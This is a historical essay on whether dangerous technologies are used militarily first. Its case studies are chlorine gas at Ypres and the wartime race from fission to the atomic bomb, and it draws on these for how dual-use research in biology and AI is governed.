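# Military first use of dangerous technologies and what it implies for governing dual-use research

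## The question, the terms and how to test the claim

Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron, which releases part of the energy inside the nucleus. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. Less than seven years later, on 6 and 9 August 1945, the United States dropped fission bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fission did not supply the public with electricity until the 1950s.

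That order of events suggests that states generally use dangerous technologies in war first, and that civil uses follow. If so, a government that funds risky work in biology or artificial intelligence (AI) should expect the armed forces to be the first users and plan for it. If the order depended on one particular war, and on decisions that a few people could have made differently, then governments and scientists have more influence over how such technologies are used. Policy writers already rely heavily on the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it, so a misreading of that history would spread widely.

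### Terms

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can serve both civil and harmful or military ends. Hahn's experiment is an example, since the reaction he found drives both reactors and bombs. Official definitions are narrower. The 2012 U.S. policy, as worded in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from the federal health emergencies office, ASPR, covered only life sciences research that people could reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield something that could be directly misused to pose a significant threat. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced that policy and its successors. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could do serious harm to society. It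 mostly leaves purely computational research alone.

Neither definition suits a comparison across a century of technologies, because both leave out chemistry, physics and nearly all of AI. The 2012 wording also depends on foresight, which is often missing. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that physicists did not see that fission might sustain a chain reaction until after the news of Hahn's result spread in January 1939. A reviewer in December 1938 might well have passed the experiment as harmless. Many life scientists today may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). The broad sense avoids this problem because it depends on what the results can do.

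The *first application* of a technology is its first practical use, civil or military, outside the laboratory or test site. The atomic bomb's first application was the bombing of Hiroshima, not the test explosion in New Mexico three weeks earlier. The reactors that made plutonium for the bomb were arguably an earlier application of fission, but they served the same military purpose, so the first application was military either way.

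*Combat use* means use against an enemy in war, as distinct from developing, testing or stockpiling. In its 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb with more than a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but no state has ever used a hydrogen bomb in combat.

A *wartime programme* is a state-directed effort, begun or greatly enlarged because of a war, to turn knowledge into something useful for that war. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bombs, fits this definition closely. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on atomic work in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the three years after it committed itself.

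### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that the military always gets there first may mean any of three things:

1. Funding: the military paid for the development.
2. First application: the first practical use was military.
3. Combat use: once the weapon was ready, somebody used it against an enemy.

All three hold for the atomic bomb, which is probably why they are hard to keep apart. For other technologies, only some of them hold. Armed forces put the hydrogen bomb into service as a deterrent, which is a military application, but they have never used it in combat. The U.S. Air Force paid for work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists those aircraft among the projects that states gave up because of risk and cost, so in that case military money led to no application.

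For a wartime weapons programme, the claim that a technology's first application was military is close to true by definition, because a state that sets out to make a weapon and succeeds gets a weapon. The managers of the Manhattan Project worked to a timetable for having bombs before the war ended, and they were not asked to deliver a power station. Reporting that the first application was military therefore repeats what the government ordered. The claim is informative only where the researchers had not set out to make a weapon.

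One argument would rescue it. In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul grants that the war and the state's money turned atomic research towards a bomb. But he maintains that the bomb would have come first anyway because it is by far the simplest way to use atomic energy, and industry has to solve all the bomb's problems as well as others. If he were right, the order would follow from the physics and it would hardly matter who paid. The engineering record makes this doubtful. The plutonium bomb needed a working reactor first, and a reactor can run on natural uranium, without the isotope separation that took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Industry could therefore build a power station without solving some of the bomb's most expensive problems.

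The two remaining decisions, to start a weapons programme and to use the weapon in combat, are the ones that matter here, and people can have quite different reasons for each. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, wrote the memorandum that started the British atomic programme. They feared that Germany would build a bomb, believed that no shelter could protect against it, and concluded that the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb. They urged Britain to produce one as fast as possible, even if it had no intention of attacking with it. Germany never came close to a working bomb, and the United States used the weapon on Japan, so the argument Frisch and Peierls had made for starting the programme could not justify that use.

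### General pattern or specific circumstances

Ellul gives the fullest statement of the view that combat use follows from a general pattern. He uses "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, which includes machines but also the organisation of armies, police work and propaganda. He argues, roughly, that competition forces everyone to adopt the efficient method, because only a technical force can stand up to another technical force. He thinks individuals matter little, because several countries reach the same discovery together when the conditions are ripe. In 1939, he notes, atomic research stood at almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. He also argues that nobody can keep the peaceful techniques and reject the warlike ones, since they are the same techniques. He concludes that whoever holds the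 bomb will be led to use it, because everything technical is "necessarily used as soon as it is available". He quotes with approval the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

The argument is weakest where it moves from building a weapon to using it. Competition and simultaneous discovery are good reasons to expect that several states would try to build a bomb, as several did, but they give no reason to expect that a state which has one will drop it. For that step Ellul offers only the general law, which is the claim in dispute. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, reports that many critics have found him fatalistic, though it adds in his defence that he wrote the book in the early 1950s, when the world war was a fresh memory and the arms race was under way. That is a fair excuse, and also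 a reason for caution, because Ellul was writing after the atomic bomb had been used within weeks of its first test and before the decades of stockpiling without combat use that followed.

The rival answer is that combat use depended on specific circumstances: who was fighting whom, when the weapon was ready, what the leaders believed, and how they expected the enemy to respond. Ord's history supplies much of the evidence for it. He treats the bomb as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it and only one finished in time. He also names sixteen people who, in his judgement, changed the course of events, some of them perhaps by a year or more. One was Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, who kept a crucial British report from his own scientists for five months. If the bomb had not been ready until August 1946,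 the war might have been over and the bomb never used in combat. Ord calls the list subjective and warns that it favours people whose actions were easy to observe and turned out to matter. The list shows that individuals could shift the timetable, but not how often they do.

Accidents can also produce patterns that look like laws. *Path dependence* means that earlier decisions narrow later ones, through sunk costs, habits and the need to coordinate with others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of British railways, where the industry's conflict over track width was settled politically, by the Gauge Act of 1846. If military money happens to shape a technology early on, the military may stay its main user for decades, and a later observer will see a regular pattern rather than the early choice that led to it.

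Belief in the pattern can also produce it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Frisch, for example, later explained that he kept working on the weapon because the idea was reasonably obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

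The two answers lead to different predictions about weapons that a state finished but did not use. If Ellul is right, such weapons should be rare, and should have gone unused only because the war ended first or the army had no means of delivery. It would count heavily against him if a state at war had a working weapon, could deliver it and stood to gain from using it, but still held back until the end. If circumstances decide, there should be a fair number of such states, and identifiable conditions should explain why some states used their weapons and others did not. These might include fear of *retaliation in kind* (an answer to an attack with the same type of weapon), doubt among commanders that the weapon would help, and a personal or legal objection at the top. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) states the general form of this view, that safety concerns, taboos and chance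 have kept many inventions from deployment. But its examples, such as the wheel in Mesoamerica, are of things that a civilisation never invented, so they give little support to the claim about weapons that were ready to use.

A fair test must stop either side from explaining away every counterexample. A defender of Ellul can say that a stockpile which deters the enemy is "in use", in which case no weapon could count against him. The definition of combat use rules that out. Someone who explains the outcome by circumstances can always find some circumstance after the event, so a useful explanation has to name conditions that recur in other cases with the same effect.

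### The selection problem

A sample of weapons drawn from memory will make combat use look more common than it is, because weapons become famous largely by being used. Most people can name the atomic bomb and the poison gas of the First World War, but far fewer can name a weapon that a state manufactured in quantity during a war and never fired. As an invented example, suppose that states at war finish twenty new weapons and use five of them, a rate of 25 per cent. A reader who has heard of all five, but of only one of the other fifteen, will put the rate at five in six, or 83 per cent.

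Maas makes this point about restraint in general. He writes that people remember new weapons and failures of arms control, while unfinished projects remain obscure. He thinks his own long list of abandoned technologies is probably too short, since it includes only cases with public records. He adds that when a state gives up a promising weapon, later observers tend to assume it could never have worked.

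Most of Maas's examples ended before a weapon existed. For instance, states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. These cases are good evidence about decisions to start and continue a programme, and they count against the idea that states build everything they can. They are only indirect evidence about combat use. Weapons that were produced are more useful for studying that question, and we can also rule out the explanation that states held back because the weapon was impossible to make.

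A test therefore needs cases of both use and restraint. Chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915, the atomic bomb in 1945 and Japan's biological weapons were all used. Germany did not use the nerve agents it stockpiled in the Second World War, and Britain and the United States did not use their biological weapons of the same period. Because these cases were chosen by outcome, the proportion of used to unused weapons among them does not show how often states use such weapons. But a single clear case of restraint, with the weapon ready and the opportunity there, is enough to refute Ellul's "necessarily", though not a milder "usually". Comparing cases that are similar in most respects but end differently also helps to isolate the conditions that mattered. Biological weapons are the most promising for this comparison because several states worked on them during the same war and did not all act alike.

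The last two cases, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms) and AI, began in peacetime. In neither case did a government order a weapon at the outset, so the definition doesn't settle whether civil or military applications came first, and the order has to be established from the evidence. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses across most of the economy, like electricity. She replies that a comparison can teach something even where the two sides differ, since discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The difference still affects how the claim can be tested. Because AI has thousands of applications, where fission had a few large, datable ones, a historian who wants to know whether the first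 application was military has to examine each AI system separately, such as a translation program or a targeting tool, and not AI as a whole.

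## Chlorine gas at Ypres, 1915

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened several thousand steel cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, call the attack the first use of a weapon of mass destruction. Military use came first in the nuclear case, but civil industry had used chlorine for more than a century before the attack, and no army had paid for its development. So the claim about combat use holds for chlorine, but the claims about military funding and a military first application do not.

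### A chemical in everyday use

Chlorine is a greenish-yellow gas, heavier than air, that attacks the lungs. Before 1914, textile and paper mills bleached with it, dye makers used it, and some towns had begun to disinfect drinking water with it. The large German chemical companies made it in bulk and sold it as a liquid under pressure. Olivier Lepick writes in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017) that France made so little that it depended entirely on German imports of liquid chlorine.

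Germany could therefore attack with gas without first building a weapons industry. Margit Szöllösi-Janze, another contributor to that volume, notes that the chemical plants needed little adaptation and that ordinary oxygen cylinders could hold the chlorine. The army began training its gas units in January 1915 and attacked in April.

### Ammonia and the shortage of explosives

Fritz Haber, the chemist who proposed the chlorine cloud, had already made a much more important dual-use discovery. Before the war he found a way to make ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen from the air under high pressure, using a catalyst. Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch had turned this into an industrial process by 1912. Ammonia is a raw material for fertiliser, and the world's food supply still depends on the process. But ammonia also reacts with oxygen to form nitric acid, which factories need to make explosives.

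Germany had relied on saltpetre (a natural nitrate) from Chile for fertiliser and explosives, and the British naval blockade threatened to cut off the supply. The army was seriously short of munitions within a few months of trench warfare. Haber helped negotiate the contracts under which industry expanded ammonia production for the army. Friedrich and James maintain that without his process the saltpetre would have run out within months and Germany would have lost abruptly. That may be a little too strong, since Germany had some smaller sources of nitrogen, but the process clearly helped it keep fighting.

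Ammonia probably contributed to far more deaths than chlorine. Friedrich and James cite an estimate that gas of all kinds killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war, while the military historian Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the figure at about 18,000. At least 10 million soldiers died in total, many of them from high explosives. Yet few people would call ammonia synthesis a weapon. Unlike that of fission, its military value was easy to foresee, because everyone in the trade knew that fertiliser and explosives needed the same nitrates. Stopping the research because of its military value would have meant giving up the fertiliser too.

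The shortage of explosives also made the army more receptive to gas. Renn (2017), in his *Introduction* to the same volume, reports that in September 1914 the military suggested using by-products of explosives manufacture as chemical weapons, which also suited the chemical companies. Haber's institute in Berlin spent the autumn looking for substitutes for scarce war materials. In December an explosion killed one of Haber's colleagues during an attempt to make a substance that could act as both an irritant and a propellant. The institute then gave up significant work on explosives and moved towards poison gas.

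### How the army came to choose chlorine

By the autumn of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug themselves into trenches that artillery and infantry could not break. In September 1914 Max Bauer, an officer at the German Supreme Army Command, suggested to its chief, Erich von Falkenhayn, that chemicals might help in trench fighting. This was probably the first such proposal. Falkenhayn set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers, which did not at first include Haber.

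The committee began with irritants and had little success. In October 1914 the Germans fired shells containing a sneezing powder, known as *Ni-Stoff*, at British and Indian troops at Neuve-Chapelle, who did not notice it. In January 1915 they tried *T-Stoff*, a tear-producing liquid, against the Russians at Bolimów in Poland, but it was too cold for the liquid to evaporate. Falkenhayn then wanted something lethal, which he described as substances that "incapacitate permanently".

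Haber, who had joined the committee by then, proposed chlorine. Because it is heavier than air, it would sink into trenches and dugouts that protected men from shellfire. He preferred to deliver it in artillery shells, but the army needed to save ammunition, so he suggested releasing it from cylinders when the wind was right. The army tried to test the idea at a proving ground near Cologne in January but gave up because the gas was too dangerous. The Supreme Command decided to test it in battle instead.

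Many senior officers detested the plan. Two senior commanders raised moral and military objections, according to Jones, and Falkenhayn doubted that the cloud would work. The prevailing wind on the Western Front was a practical difficulty because it blew from the west, towards the German lines. A few people warned that the enemy would soon reply with its own gas. The leadership ignored them, apparently because it believed that the Allies could not make enough of the chemicals.

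Two generals in Flanders, Berthold von Deimling and Emil Ilse, who wanted to take the ground around Ypres, supported the plan. Deimling later wrote that "War is self-defense that knows no rules." Ypres probably became the site as much because they were willing as because of its military value.

This history doesn't fit Ellul's view that armies necessarily use whatever is technically available. Chlorine had been on the market for decades, and Europe had fought several wars since then without a gas cloud. A defender of Ellul could reply that the weapon was the cloud, not the chemical, and that the army used it within months of thinking of it. But the cloud required only standard industrial goods and a favourable wind. The new elements in 1915 were the deadlock in the trenches, the shortage of shells, Haber's unusual energy and two generals who agreed to try the weapon. Other countries were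 also experimenting with irritants, so somebody might well have used a lethal gas later in the war. Haber and the generals at least determined when it happened and on what scale.

### The attack of 22 April

The gas units, posing as "disinfection crews", reached Ypres in February. At Haber's urging, the army gave many of their officer posts to scientists. Otto Hahn, who later discovered fission, also served in them. Enemy shells hit some of the cylinders, and the escaping gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. On 2 April, a small test cloud seriously injured both Haber and Bauer. After two weeks without a suitable wind south of Ypres, the troops had to dig in about 6,000 cylinders again north of the town.

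At least two German deserters described the plan to the French, and at least one produced a crude gas mask. But earlier chemical attacks had achieved so little that the Allies expected nothing worse.

Unfavorable wind forced the Germans to call off seven attempts before it turned late in the afternoon of 22 April and they released the gas. Friedrich and James give the quantity as 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders (1,600 large and 4,130 small) along about 6 km of front. ChemistryViews' *How Chemicals Became Weapons* gives 170 metric tons and nearly 6,000 cylinders. The French troops, who included reservists and North African soldiers, had no protection. Chlorine irritates the lungs so badly that they fill with fluid, and men who could not escape began to drown in it, while most of the others ran.

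Estimates of the casualties vary widely:

- Allied propaganda claimed 5,000 dead and 10,000 wounded.
- ChemistryViews gives more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured.
- Friedrich and James give about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, with the caution that these are reported figures.
- Jones puts the dead at somewhere between 800 and 1,400 and says that an exact count is impossible.

The highest figure differs from the rest because the Allies exaggerated it, partly to influence opinion in neutral America. The remaining uncertainty is harder to resolve because the French lost the ground where their men had fallen and could not count the bodies. In the confusion, it would also have been difficult to separate the dead from prisoners and men who had fled. German reports mention few dead in the captured trenches, and Piet Chielens of the In Flanders Fields Museum at Ypres has argued for a much lower casualty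 total than historians used to accept. A death toll of around 1,000 is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence for it is not strong.

The Germans advanced about two and a half miles by nightfall, their largest gain since trench warfare began, and captured 60 guns. They could not go further because the Supreme Command, doubting the weapon, had not assembled enough reserves. Their infantry also moved cautiously for fear of walking into their own gas, while Canadian and Belgian troops held out on the flanks. Haber later complained that Germany would have won the war if it had launched a full offensive instead of an experiment, but that seems unlikely. An army cannot easily keep a large reserve waiting for weeks until the wind changes, and nine more chlorine attacks during the following month gained only a few short lengths of trench, against defenders who had little more than wet pads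 over their mouths.

### Whether the attack broke the Hague rules

Germany, France and Britain had all accepted rules on the conduct of war at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Separate regulations on land warfare, agreed in 1899 and renewed with small changes in 1907, prohibited poison and poisoned weapons in article 23(a) and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering in article 23(e).

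Germany argued in its defence that a cylinder is not a projectile. This is a correct reading of the 1899 declaration, and the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the king much the same four days after the attack. Ulf Schmidt, in Friedrich and colleagues, suggests that the Germans chose cylinders partly for this reason. But Haber had wanted shells and gave way only to save ammunition, so the legal advantage may have been just a side benefit. Haber testified in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently reviewed the law himself, but the historian Isabel Hull found no documents from the time that explain the decision.

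The defence is much weaker against article 23(a), which does not mention projectiles. German lawyers replied that gas was not "poison" in the article's sense. Their reading had some basis, since most commentators before the war had thought only of such things as poisoned wells, food and weapons, as the legal historian Miloš Vec shows in his survey of the debate in the same volume. A French professor, Antoine Pillet, even wrote in 1918 that the article covered only liquid and solid poisons. Another French jurist, Frantz Despagnet, had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1905, when he compared poisoning the air with poisoning water. Despagnet's reading seems better, because it is hard to see why states would forbid a single gas shell but permit the release of 150 tons of gas from cylinders. Still, the declaration did contain a loophole, which its drafters had left open because they were regulating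 a weapon that did not yet exist.

Germany also argued that France had used gas first. The French army had indeed fired rifle grenades filled with a chemical irritant since August 1914. Haber described the substance as highly toxic, but 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* classes it as tear gas and calls the grenades extremely ineffective. German writers also pointed to a French instruction on gas grenades and cartridges dated 21 February 1915. By then German gas units had finished their training and were arriving at Ypres, so the instruction cannot have prompted the plan. Vec points out that calling the attack a reprisal also undermines the rest of the defence, because a reprisal answers a breach of the law and so presupposes that the law applied.

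The 1925 Geneva Protocol later banned the use of gas in war without reference to projectiles. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts how the negotiators ran into the dual-use problem when they tried to control toxic chemicals.

### Allied retaliation

Within 48 hours, France decided to retaliate in kind, with almost no political debate. The government left the matter to the army and held that the German attack had released France from its Hague obligations. Britain's commander in the field, Sir John French, asked within a day for similar weapons, but the war minister, Lord Kitchener, replied that he must consult the government before Britain fell "to the level of the degraded Germans". The cabinet agreed after five days and told him to "use anything he could get invented".

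The Allies took much longer to produce gas than to decide to use it. Britain, which had a chlorine works at Runcorn, released its first cloud at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. The wind was unfavourable there too. More than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases and seven reportedly died, while the reports show no German deaths from the gas. France had to import chlorine from Runcorn and build its own plants, and did not release a cloud until February 1916. The German leaders were right that the Allies were short of chlorine, but they greatly overestimated how long the shortage would protect them.

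The Hague rules delayed one French chemical weapon by perhaps half a year, but could not keep it out of use once gas warfare had become routine. In June 1915 France ordered shells filled with hydrocyanic acid, a lethal poison. The government held them back because they would plainly have violated the 1899 declaration, and the army first fired them at Verdun in February 1916.

Ellul's argument about competition explains the Allies' use of lethal gas much better than Germany's. Once Germany had used it, the two Allied governments followed almost at once, despite their moral objections. Germany had no enemy with lethal gas clouds to match, and it acted partly because it believed the enemy could not respond in kind. Haber came to see how important this was. In 1917 he warned against using mustard gas, a blistering agent, unless Germany could win within a year, before the Allies made their own.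 The army used it that July, and France was producing it by the following summer. In the next world war the European powers again had gas, but they did not use it on the battlefield.

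## Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1945: why the bomb came before the power station

Chlorine was already an industrial product when the German army made a weapon of it, but fission had no practical use when Hahn discovered it in December 1938. Most of the early work in France and the United States aimed at producing power. Work on the bomb overtook work on power between 1940 and 1942, and the committee papers of those years show fairly clearly why.

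### One reaction, two machines

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments fly apart with great energy and usually release two or three new neutrons. If at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself in a *chain reaction*. Without one, fission has no practical use, because a single nucleus releases far too little energy. Ord puts the necessary multiplication at a factor of more than 10²⁰.

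In a reactor, each fission causes on average exactly one more, so the chain reaction runs at a steady rate that operators can adjust while they draw off the heat. In a bomb, each fission causes more than one, so the number of fissions grows exponentially until the material blows apart. If every fission caused two more, the eightieth round alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium, and all eighty rounds would take less than a millionth of a second.

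The two machines also need different materials. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. A reactor can run on natural uranium if it contains a *moderator*, a substance such as graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A bomb needs concentrated fissile material. One way to get it is to separate out the uranium-235, which is very laborious because it is chemically identical to uranium-238, the common isotope. The other is to make plutonium, which forms from uranium-238 inside a running reactor. A large uranium reactor built to generate electricity therefore also produces a possible bomb material.

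### Both uses from the start

On 1, 2 and 3 May 1939, four months before the war, the physicist Frédéric Joliot and his team in Paris took out three patents (Europhysics News, 2009). According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *This Week in Nuclear History*, the first covered a basic reactor, with a moderator and a way of turning the heat into steam. The second covered ways of controlling the reaction, including rods that absorb neutrons. At the same time, the team prepared a separate application explicitly about atomic bombs. Joliot then went straight to Brussels to propose an industrial partnership to the company that owned the most important uranium mines, and it made eight tons of uranium oxide available to him.

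Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August, which the physicist Leo Szilard prepared with him, also named both uses. *France's Oppenheimer* (Physics Today, 2025) points out that its operative paragraph names Joliot before Fermi and Szilard. That paragraph mentions "vast amounts of power" and new radioactive elements first. Einstein then turned to bombs, which he called conceivable but much less certain, and imagined one carried by boat destroying a port. Henry Smyth, who wrote the official American account of the project in 1945, recalls in its chapter *Statement Of The Problem* that many public statements in 1939 and 1940 also drew attention to uranium for both explosives and controlled power.

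In July, Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), which examined Frisch and Peierls's idea, wrote one report on a bomb and another on power. The bomb report has 13 typed pages and two appendices, while the power report has only four pages. The committee also noted that the Americans were putting most of their effort into energy rather than a bomb.

Some of the early interest in nuclear power was also military. Once the war began, the French programme aimed mainly to produce energy for the war effort, according to the Nuclear Museum in the United States. In March 1940 the French armaments minister had the world's main stock of heavy water brought from Norway for the programme. American advisers thought first of powering submarines and other ships. Even if a reactor had been ready before the bomb during the war, its first use would probably have been military.

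### Why the bomb moved ahead

The British committee judged both uses of fission by whether they could affect the war. It thought the processes for which heavy water was useful, which then meant reactors, were "not likely to be of immediate war value", but that a bomb might be. The committee had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 it considered a bomb practicable, likely to be decisive, and possible by the end of 1943. It added that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before then, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

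Fear of Germany made the deadline more pressing. The committee knew that the Germans had gone to much trouble to get heavy water, and it warned that its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". In Washington, a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reached a similar view in May 1941. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission first. Neither government did much to check whether the fear was justified. Ord notes with some surprise that the two allies did very little spying on the German project until after the Normandy landings of June 1944, by which time the American plants were largely built.

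Compton's report also gives some idea of what would have happened if the two uses had received equal support. His committee hoped for a first chain reaction within about 18 months, and Enrico Fermi's team achieved one in Chicago almost exactly on that schedule, on 2 December 1942. The committee expected power for ships to take at least three more years and thought bombs could hardly be ready before 1945, so a ship's reactor and a bomb might have arrived at about the same time. The bomb was ready in 1945, but the navy decided to develop a submarine reactor only in 1950, and the submarine first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. Although the committee expected serious engineering problems with ship reactors and its forecasts were rough, those forecasts give little support to the idea that the physics alone put the bomb ten years ahead.

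Money was much of the reason the bomb came first. By November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) was concentrating on an explosive, which its committee thought might dominate military action within a few years. On 15 December 1942, less than two weeks after the Chicago experiment, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked for at least $315 million more in *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942). That was more than twenty times the $15 million the country had spent before it fully committed itself. At its peak in 1944, by Ord's figures, the project took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP and employed about 125,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Still, the whole programme cost only about as much as nine days of the American war effort.

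The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), attributes most of the expense to the schedule. Whenever the managers had several methods to choose from, they paid for all of them at once in case some failed. When copper ran short, they borrowed 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. Only a government at war would spend money this way, and even one at war might have hesitated if it had known the price at the start. The MAUD Committee estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. According to Ord, the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times that estimate.

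An electricity company had no comparable reason to pay. Coal and oil were cheap, and customers would not pay more for electricity from uranium, so a reactor had to compete with an ordinary boiler on price. The bomb had to compete with conventional bombing, which was very expensive. The MAUD Committee calculated that uranium would be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same damage. Even after the war, American utilities did little nuclear research of their own. The economist Vernon Ruttan writes in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that they assumed a reactor was "just another way to boil water".

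Industry had some interest in nuclear energy. In 1941 the chemical company ICI was working on using it with Hans Halban, one of Joliot's former colleagues, according to papers in the Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee* file. But no company could match what the American government spent on the bomb.

These priorities had a strange result at Hanford, in Washington State, where the army built large reactors to make plutonium. The reactors produced enormous amounts of heat, which the operators removed by pumping water from the Columbia River through them and back into the river. Nobody had asked for electricity, and generating it would have required a much hotter design that would have delayed the plutonium. So by early 1945 the United States had working industrial reactors but no nuclear electricity.

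### Five programmes and one bomb

If war were enough to turn fission into a weapon, the other major powers should also have come close to building one. The table draws mainly on Ord's account.

| Country | Wartime commitment | Main obstacles | Result by the end of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor until 1942, then far larger than anyone else's | Three years under a poorly run committee | Uranium and plutonium bombs |
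| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Shortage of scientists and spare industry; a faulty measurement of graphite | Joined the American project; own bomb in 1952 |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | The same mistake about graphite; too little heavy water; an inefficient reactor layout | A reactor that came close to a chain reaction |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back after the German invasion of 1941; about 50 people in 1943 | Very little uranium; a mistaken belief that reactors needed enriched uranium | No reactor; own bomb in 1949 |
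| Japan | About 100 researchers from 1941 | Very little uranium | No reactor or bomb |

Germany is the most instructive case. Its war office set up a secret project in the spring of 1939, before the war began and well before Britain or the United States made a serious effort. By July 1940 its physicists had worked out that a reactor could make a new element suitable for a bomb, so at that point they were not far behind, at least in theory.

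In the first half of 1942, the German army and then the armaments minister, Albert Speer, decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale because they did not think one could be ready in time to affect the war. The physicists continued with modest funds, mostly on a reactor. A wrong measurement had led them to reject graphite, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Most of their experiments used layers of uranium, and they tried the more efficient lattice only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

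Technical errors and a small budget are enough to explain why Germany failed to build a bomb. Some of the German scientists suggested after the war that they had been reluctant to give Hitler one, which may be true of individuals.

The United States committed itself to building a bomb in the same year, 1942, although its advisers had said that one could hardly be ready before 1945. The Germans and the Americans had broadly similar expectations about the timing but drew opposite conclusions. Compton's committee was planning for "a struggle which may continue for a decade or more", and American factories were out of reach of enemy bombers, so the United States could accept a long development time. Germany was fighting a huge land war in the Soviet Union and needed weapons that it could use soon.

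The war set back fission work in France and the Soviet Union. Joliot's team stopped its experiments when the Germans invaded in 1940, hid its uranium in a Moroccan mine and sent its heavy water to England with two of its members. The Soviet government gave fission a much lower priority in 1941, when it was fighting for survival. It expanded the work again after its spies reported on the foreign programmes, and did so greatly after Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked.

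The pressure of war led all five powers to investigate the bomb, but only a rich country with spare industry and several years to wait went on to build one. Most of the five decided that they did not have the resources, or did not have them yet. This fits poorly with Ellul's view that competition forces everyone to adopt the most effective method.

### Radioactive poison as a weapon

Compton's committee named a third military use, which it listed first because it seemed the quickest to achieve. Aircraft could scatter radioactive material from a reactor over enemy territory, perhaps as early as 1943. Such a *radiological weapon* harms people through radiation, without a nuclear explosion.

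The idea came up again inside the Manhattan Project in the spring of 1943, when Fermi suggested to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, that radioactive material might be used to poison German food. Oppenheimer took it seriously, but replied in May that they should not attempt it unless they could poison enough food to kill half a million men. Later that year Compton and the chemists James Conant and Harold Urey examined radioactive contamination as a weapon. They linked any American preparations mainly to retaliation in kind if Germany used it first. The army also sent radiation detectors with the forces that landed in Normandy, in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches. They had not, and the United States never used a radiological weapon either.

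This is only modest evidence of restraint. The army never had a finished radiological weapon, and the bomb was taking up most of the project's scientists and money. Oppenheimer's reply does not read like a moral objection either, since he doubted whether the poison would kill enough people. But the episode does show that the same project, with the same scientists and enemy, developed one military use of fission and left another aside.

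### The first civil uses

The first civil product of the wartime reactors was medical. In August 1946 the government laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent a small quantity of radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St Louis. The carbon came from a reactor that had begun as a test plant for plutonium. Joliot and his wife, Irène Joliot-Curie, had discovered how to make artificial radioactive elements in 1934, and doctors and biologists were using them by the end of the decade, but a reactor could supply far more.

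Nuclear electricity took longer to develop than the bomb. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho produced enough to light four bulbs. A small Soviet station at Obninsk, near Moscow, began supplying a public grid in June 1954. The much larger British station at Calder Hall followed in 1956, and it also made plutonium for British weapons.

The first civil use came about one year after the first military use if we count medical isotopes, and about nine years after if we count grid electricity. Isotopes came sooner because they needed only a working reactor and a way to ship the product. A power station needed a reactor that could run hot and safely for years, as well as turbines and a buyer for the electricity.

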